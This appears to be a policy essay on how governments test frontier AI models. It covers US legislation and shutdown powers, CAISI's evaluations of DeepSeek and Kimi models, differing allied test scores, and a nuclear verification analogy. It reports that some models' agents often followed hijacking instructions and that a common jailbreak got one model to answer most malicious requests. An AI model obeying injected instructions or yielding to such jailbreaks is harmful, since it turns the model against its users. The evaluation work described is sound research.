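Legal authority could not make the tests valid. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and found that its key requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, makes a similar point in arguing for licensed private assessors. It says that experts can't yet tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe, and that a paying market would draw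 money and talent into solving that problem. That may be right, but a market could also reward the assessors who are easiest to satisfy.

A badly drafted statute could discourage better methods. The July FRONTIER text requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding. A Secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment. Congress could close this gap by requiring an assessment for every final order and making the Secretary explain the method used.

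Congress could also leave the hardest value judgement to officials. FRONTIER's standard for a company's precautions is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nearly everyone can agree to that, because it doesn't specify how many cures or how much profit would justify a given chance of 50 deaths. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary would weigh the benefits against the risk and would not need the agreement of the department's AI security chief. The president can dismiss the secretary at any time.

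Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed way to shut down advanced models. That support does not settle who should hold the shutdown power, because voters who want it to exist may not trust this Secretary, or the next one, to use it.

The best arrangement is probably to keep early testing voluntary, since testers learn more from a willing developer, and to let officials block a model only under a statute. The statute should limit the grounds for blocking to a short list of dangers, and the power should expire unless Congress renews it. A president who wanted to punish a company for its politics would then need a Secretary willing to sign a false finding, show the company the evidence for it, and defend the finding before a judge.

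## Acceptance by other countries

An American law could require an American company to act on a test result, but it would give the French or Kenyan government no reason to believe the result. Foreign officials may suspect that the testers are helping their own country's companies. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and one of CAISI's duties is to defend American technology abroad. Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle between countries than within one, since officials who won't publish a threshold at home are unlikely to share it with a foreign government.

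Governments also disagree about which risks matter. CAISI measures how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's claims. Kenya wrote test tasks about phishing and impersonation for an international exercise. Both choices are reasonable, but a test designed around US concerns may be of little use to Kenya.

### Relying, repeating and testing together

A government can rely on another country's result, repeat the test itself, or run a test jointly with the other country.

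Relying on another country's test result saves time and money, but it requires confidence in the foreign tester. For decades, most countries let Boeing aircraft fly largely because the US Federal Aviation Administration had approved them. After a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model within a day and Europe soon followed, both before the United States did. European regulators insisted on their own review and test flights before they let the plane return.

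Repeating a test requires less trust than accepting another team's result, but it requires more access, because the second team needs the model, the tasks and the first team's settings. Foreign experts could accept the encryption standard AES partly because they could attack it themselves. They can't do that with a closed AI model unless its developer gives them access.

Teams that test together can compare records and find out why their results differ. But their tests are somewhat less independent, because if they share code, a mistake in it can affect every team's results.

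### What CAISI found in Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI released its first such evaluation in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

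CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. The security gap was wider. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also compared prices, counted downloads, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

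In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model solved 40 percent of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. But Kimi beat GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss on one mathematics test. It was more censored in Chinese, agreeing with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7 percent in English.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It compared the model with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks in five subjects. To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) together:

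chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

In their July test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI found that the model never gained full control of the target program in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 completed the attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

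*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported overall scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2 percent for the unnamed American models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's highest published score for a named American model on the same benchmark was 57.2 percent. At least one of the unnamed models was therefore probably much stronger than that model.

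### Security measurement and trade rivalry

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He called relying on foreign AI dangerous and short-sighted.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models "a political hit piece disguised as science". He pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in them. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, but a downloaded model run privately does not. Hartford accused NIST of blurring this distinction by counting downloads while warning about national security. He also objected that outsiders couldn't check the private benchmarks, and that CAISI had looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias.

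Hartford makes AI models with few restrictions, so he has a stake in open models, and some of his criticisms are mistaken. He complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. A model that follows a malicious instruction hidden in an email is also a security problem wherever it runs, even if it has no backdoor. But he was right that the evaluation mixed different subjects. Prices and download counts are useful for judging competition between companies, but they reveal little about whether a model is dangerous. CAISI published them alongside the hijacking results, which made it easy for Lutnick to cite all of them as reasons to buy American.

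Some Chinese readers see American security warnings in much the same way. The Chinese news site Huxiu published a translation of a CNAS report on the risks of Chinese AI, titled *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The translation's editors wrote in their introduction that these supposed threats ultimately served to lobby the American government to suppress China. CNAS had proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and that allies respond together. A Chinese developer who expects every assessment to lead to sanctions has little reason to cooperate, even if the test is good.

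The best evidence against a simple charge of bias is that CAISI has published results favorable to Chinese companies. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In July, it reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried had worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was probably more resistant than other open-weight models. An agency that only wanted to promote American products would probably have left out the favorable results.

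### Whether anyone has repeated the tests

CAISI can also reply that others can check much of its work. The Chinese models' weights are public, and so are many of the benchmarks. CAISI described its methods, and it committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4's results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to confirm that it had set up the model correctly.

Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of any of these evaluations. Outsiders don't have the private benchmarks. They would also struggle to repeat the newer comparisons' tests of American models, because the public versions of closed models might refuse tasks that CAISI's versions attempted.

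Critics have instead examined CAISI's testing choices. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) traced most of DeepSeek V4's large deficit to three benchmarks. CAISI had run only part of one and estimated the rest, kept another private, and scored the third differently from its public leaderboard. Two of the three were V4's only benchmarks for hacking and abstract reasoning, so each determined V4's result in one of the five subjects that CAISI weighted equally. Brand and Lambert also thought that CAISI's simple setup for coding tasks held models back. They disagreed about the true gap, and Lambert believed that closed models were further ahead than Brand did.

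Other people have estimated the gap from different data. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* relayed an estimate from DeepSeek's own technical paper. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. The team behind a benchmark called WeirdML compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*

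| Source | Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, relayed by CFR | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
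| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |

These estimates measure different things, but all put the Chinese or open models behind. DeepSeek's admission is especially good evidence because it went against the company's interest. The WeirdML team's results suggest that CAISI's use of private benchmarks, rather than American bias, may explain its larger estimate.

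The claim that the gap is widening is more disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda and cited an independent index in which the gap stayed roughly constant. The WeirdML team, however, found that the gap between open and closed models had grown since January 2025. A foreign government could reasonably accept that DeepSeek V4 trailed the best American models while doubting that it was exactly eight months behind or that the gap was widening.

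### When friendly governments got different scores

Even allies can get different results when they test the same model. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They chose ordinary academic benchmarks because they wanted to learn how to test together. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the scores they obtained.

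The American team scored the model at 96.4 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, the British team at 94.8 and the Singaporean team at 89.9. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed this, the Singaporean team's result rose to 96.2 percent.

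On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the American team recorded a score of 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The differences came from deliberate choices, as the American team had spent longer improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. Its higher score would be more useful for a security test.

The gap of more than nine points between two allies' results is a reason to be cautious about small differences between Chinese and American models. A change of setup might explain why DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on one software benchmark, but setup alone is much less likely to explain why it trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CAISI's hacking benchmark.

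The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on testing in different languages. The third exercise tested agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants came from the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. The United States was not among them, although the hacking tests used CAISI's published version of Cybench. Those tests did not check CAISI's findings about Chinese models.

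One part of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two AI models graded the results and disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 percent of cases. The AI graders were more lenient than the humans in most languages. In the hacking part, the agents ran into faults in their simulated computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

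*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of hacking benchmark affected scores far more than most changes of setup did. Model E solved 67.5 percent of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark but only 10.5 percent in Cybench. Results also varied by chance, with Model F solving 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failing them on others. Two careful teams making one attempt at each task could therefore easily get different results.

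The published accounts of the exercise also differ on which model did worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. It was Model F in UK AISI's summary but Model E in the full report. Neither document names the models, so outsiders can't rerun the test to find out which account is right.

The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Best Practice* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so Chinese testers have no say in methods that members may use on Chinese models. The network's guidance leaves out studies of human uplift.

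### Britain and the United States

CAISI and UK AISI have worked together more closely on security. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that they had jointly tested an Anthropic model, but that people were already worried about the American institute's future. The partnership continued after the US presidency changed hands and both institutes were renamed.

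Britain and the United States have exchanged signals intelligence since the 1940s and nuclear-weapons information under a 1958 agreement, so their officials already have rules for handling each other's secrets. Few other countries have such arrangements. Kenya has nothing comparable with the United States, so Kenyan testers would probably see much less of a classified test.

British participation should make a result somewhat more credible in other countries, because British officials have less reason than American officials do to promote American companies. It would probably do little to persuade Beijing, which may see Britain mainly as an American ally. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 would have been more convincing if the institutes had published separate scores. They reported a single set, so readers can't tell whether each team measured the same thing and got the same answer.

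Cooperation on tests also doesn't give Britain a say in American decisions. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users still lost access to the model when the Commerce Department acted.

### Two nuclear explosions in 1988

Rivals with far more reason to distrust each other have agreed on a measurement before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for years, and in the 1980s American officials said the Soviets had probably violated it.

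Part of the argument was about rock. Scientists estimated a distant explosion's size, or yield, from the seismic waves it produced, and those waves lost less strength under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk than under the American one in Nevada. Seismologists have fitted formulas for each site, with the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

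By these formulas, a legal 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who used the Nevada formula by mistake would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets were cheating. American analysts did correct for the difference in rock, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August, and the second was at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the yield from how quickly the cable shortened. Soviet scientists brought their own instruments, and both countries also recorded the seismic waves. The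 two sides agreed to limit what the equipment could record so that it would not reveal how the bombs worked.

Each country had its own instruments in the ground, so neither had to take the other's word for the yield. The experiment also gave both sides explosions of known yield to check their seismic estimates against. In June 1990 they signed detailed rules for verifying the treaty, which came into force that December.

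### What rivals could copy for AI

Several things made the nuclear problem easier. An explosion has one yield, whereas a model's score depends on its tools, its instructions and how long it can work. Soviet scientists could measure an American bomb without acquiring it, but a rival that obtained a closed model's weights would have the model itself. Seismometers could also detect later explosions from thousands of kilometres away, and nobody has an equivalent way to detect unreleased AI models. The bombs belonged to governments, while companies own the leading models and might refuse to take part.

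The two governments had also agreed on the 150-kiloton limit before they argued about how to measure it. The United States and China have no agreed limit on a model's hacking ability. The treaty took 16 years to come into force, and any AI model would be obsolete long before then.

American and Chinese testers could still copy the part in which the two sides compared measurements. Each side would choose an open-weight model from its own country, such as gpt-oss or Kimi K3. They would agree on the exact versions, a set of ordinary programming tasks and a computing budget. Each team would then test both models independently, as chemists test the same samples in comparison rounds, and the teams would exchange scores before discussing any differences. Neither side would have to reveal a closed model or test questions about weapons.

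The exercise would show how much two competent teams' scores can differ when neither is cheating. If the scores differed by nine points, as the American and British scores did on the reading test, both governments would know to ignore smaller gaps in each other's reports. If the scores matched, a Chinese official would have some reason to believe CAISI's next result for a Chinese model, provided that CAISI used the same methods and the official's own team could also run the test.
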